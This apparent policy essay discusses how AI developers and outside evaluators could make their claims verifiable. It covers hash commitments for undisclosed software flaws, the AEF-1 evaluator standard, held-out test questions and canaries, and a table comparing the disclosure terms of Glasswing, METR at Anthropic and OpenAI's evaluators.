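In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within a week of sending it. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the date the 90-day disclosure deadline expires, but includes no technical details. Outsiders can therefore count the reports that are still secret and see which are overdue. If Anthropic did this for the flaws it reports, readers could follow each one from report to patch. Some maintainers might object, since a long list of pending entries would show attackers which projects were overwhelmed.

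All these deadlines end in technical publication, which lets people outside the program correct mistaken claims. If an embargo ended with only a press release, the public would still be unable to check the claims.

### Committing to a text that nobody can read yet

A hash commitment lets a company prove later that it had already written a particular document. It first publishes the document's hash, or digest, the short string that changes if anyone alters the text. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one letter from lower to upper case has this effect:

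| Text | First 16 characters of the digest |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

For a software flaw, the procedure has five steps:

1. The finder writes a report and saves the exact file.
2. She computes its digest.
3. She publishes the digest somewhere with a date that she can't change later.
4. After the patch, she publishes the file.
5. Anyone can compute the digest again and compare the two.

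The file has to be hard to guess. If a company had hashed only the name of the algorithm affected by the cryptographic discovery of December 2026, an attacker could have hashed a few hundred likely names in less than a second and looked for a match. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, then reveals the string along with the file.

The choice of hash function matters too, because a weak one can let someone commit to several claims with a single digest. In 2007, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a digest and announced that it committed them to a prediction of the next US president. They had actually made 12 documents, each naming a different winner, that all had the same digest under MD5, an older function. They did this to show that they could appear to have predicted the winner, whoever it was. Designers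 built newer functions to prevent this.

Even with a perfect hash function, a finder could cheat by publishing digests of 100 guesses and later revealing only the three that turned out to be right. Readers would see three successes and might not notice the other 97 digests. To prevent this, a company has to number its digests and say what happened to every one, including those it withdrew.

In April, Anthropic used commitments for findings it couldn't yet describe, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported. Carlini and colleagues set a 135-day limit for releasing the documents behind those commitments, which gave the company until 20 August at the latest for any flaw it had reported by 7 April. It isn't clear how many documents the company has released since then, or how many are late. Anthropic's May update counted the flaws found, confirmed,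 reported and patched, but didn't mention the commitments. A column on the company's dashboard showing which commitments it had opened would answer both questions.

Even a fully opened commitment proves only that the document existed when the company published its digest. Outsiders still have to check the old code to see whether the flaw was real. The commitment also doesn't show who found it. The digest would be just as valid if a human engineer had done most of the work and the model had only written the report.

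Commitments could be more useful for claims of scale, because they would make a random sample of Anthropic's unchecked reports harder to manipulate. Anthropic could publish a digest of each report, and a public lottery could then pick which reports an outside firm reads in confidence. Anthropic couldn't improve a weak report after the draw, because the report would no longer match its digest. The firm could publish the share of reports it confirmed without describing any flaws. Anthropic could still leave bad reports off the published list of digests, so an evaluator would have to compare the list with the model's logs.

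### Terms for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, launched publicly at an event in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an individual outside evaluation. Its first version dates from December 2025.

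According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough access to the model, at least to ask it open-ended questions and ideally to examine its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power and time to explore. They must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it applies these conditions. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, reports which versions it received, and says publicly if the access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses in every public report whether it was paid. Disclosure wouldn't remove the pressure to please a client, but readers could take that pressure into account, which they couldn't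 do at first with FrontierMath.

SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but doesn't let them remove unfavorable results. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This rule takes little effort to follow, and it helped readers of METR's November report, who knew to put less weight on estimates they couldn't check.

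The statement is more useful if readers can also see where the gaps are. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's report on four companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission. In METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so readers were guaranteed to learn at least what the investigators had set out to do.

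A ban on vetoes prevents a developer from publishing only the reviews it likes. Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker rule that would let a developer block the findings but not stop the evaluator from disclosing the review's purpose and dates. Companies might accept this more easily, and the public would still know that a blocked review had taken place. But readers might take the existence of a review as a sign of approval. The paper ultimately recommends that developers not be able to suppress findings.

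The evidence that vetoes change reports is thin, and Anthropic didn't use the one it held over METR's October review.

Besides cooling-off periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assignments so that they don't grow too close to a developer's staff. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and financial auditors have such rules. In AI, rotation would waste scarce knowledge of a developer's systems, so the paper also suggests that off-site colleagues review the findings.

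Rotating evaluators is unlikely to be enough on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit on pollution auditors didn't prevent widespread false reports. A new AI evaluator who also needs to be invited back would have much the same reason to be lenient.

**Held-out tests.** SecureBio withholds some test questions from developers, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, and compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the shared ones. SecureBio also plants unique strings, called canaries, in its test files. If a model can reproduce a canary, the file was probably in its training data.

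The comparison needs enough questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of the shared questions and 60% of the held-out ones. The standard error of the gap, for *n* questions in each group, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n* + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*)

With 100 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be luck. With 20 in each, it is about 14 points, and luck could easily explain the gap. The evaluator also has to assign questions to the two groups at random.

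Held-out questions can leak when an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's computers, because the developer can record them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. NIST (2026) is also starting a voluntary program that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment. Both methods protect the test, but neither shows whether the developer supplied the same model it sells or uses internally.

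AEF-1 is only a year old, and nobody has compared evaluations that follow it with similar ones that don't. It binds evaluators who adopt it, but a developer can still refuse them access. Adan and colleagues add that organizations with good infrastructure wrote most of the existing standards, including this one, and may have assumed resources that others lack. Of the twelve African projects they studied, the two that came closest to meeting AEF-1 had a grant or their own university computers. Projects that ran on free credits from AI companies couldn't show that their access would last. None of the commercial access programs in the study made public its rules on what researchers may publish.

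### Three programs compared with the rules

The table applies the rules to Glasswing, METR's work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded evaluators. "Unknown" means the term may exist but isn't clear from what the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Failure | Rule | Glasswing | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Published criteria, open applications | Anthropic chooses; full criteria unknown | Anthropic chose METR; it has published some conflict rules | OpenAI chose; criteria unknown |
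| Dependence | Disclosed funding, no pay for results | Anthropic announced the free credits | METR takes no fee and discloses free use of models | METR takes no fee; the others' terms unknown |
| Dependence | Access that survives bad findings | Unknown | No guarantee | Unknown |
| Dependence | Rotation and cooling-off | Not designed for partners | Unknown | Unknown |
| Silence | No veto | Partners have been free to share findings since May | Yes | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
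| Silence | Statement on redactions | Unknown | Yes, in the November report | Unknown |
| Silence | Fixed end to secrecy | For software flaws, but not for the model | Unknown for redacted evidence | Unknown |
| Missing denominators | Full counts, committed to in advance | Counts for open-source scans; number of opened commitments unknown | Benchmark scores published, key measures redacted | Unknown |
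| Leaks | Limited sharing, duty to report leaks | Partners' duties unknown | Work on Anthropic's premises and equipment; reporting duty unknown | Unknown |

Glasswing comes closest to the security rules in how it handles individual flaws, which have deadlines, named recipients and eventual publication. Its rules for claims about the model are much weaker. Anthropic's dashboard gives totals for open-source software, but the figure of more than 10,000 severe flaws found by partners came without a list that anyone could sample. Partners joined to fix their software, so expecting them to work like evaluators would be unfair. If Anthropic wants to use their results as evidence, it could ask them all for the same few numbers, such as reports received, false alarms and patches.

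METR has the best publication terms of the three, and the ban on vetoes removes a serious fault in its October review. Its access is still insecure. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an evaluator's access and finances should be safe whatever it finds, and no contract in the table clearly guarantees that. Anthropic could offer access for a fixed term of several years, revocable only for a security breach. It could also let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence, which would test METR's judgment without revealing anything to rivals.

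OpenAI's column has the most gaps, partly because its agreements are only a few weeks old. The length of the delays it can request matters because two weeks would give it time to fix a security problem, as members of linux-distros do, but six months could keep a report unpublished until customers had moved on to another model. OpenAI published excerpts from its evaluators' contracts in 2025 and could fill in most of the column by doing so again.
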